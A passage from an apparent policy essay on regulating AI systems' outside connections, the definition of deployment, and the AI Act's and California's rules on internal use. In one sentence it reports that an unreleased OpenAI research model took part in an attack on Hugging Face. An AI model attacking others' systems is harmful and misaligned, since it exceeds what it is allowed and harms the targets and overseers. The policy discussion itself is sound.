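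Without further limits, such a rule would also cover millions of harmless programs. A regulator would probably have to exempt an assistant that books restaurant tables and concentrate on systems with access to things like payment networks, hospital records or power stations. A separate rule could cover contact for learning, for example by requiring a company to get a hospital's consent before training a model on the results of the hospital's patients. This would fit Benthall's advice to pay attention to who can collect and store data.

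Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as deployment. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a rule that applied only from a product's launch would not have covered it. *Beyond Training* lists the AI Act's exceptions for internal use as another difficulty. California's law goes somewhat further and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of these models.

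A rule on outside connections would hardly slow automated AI research in a sealed data centre, and it would not stop Byrnes's small team from plugging in a network cable without telling anyone.
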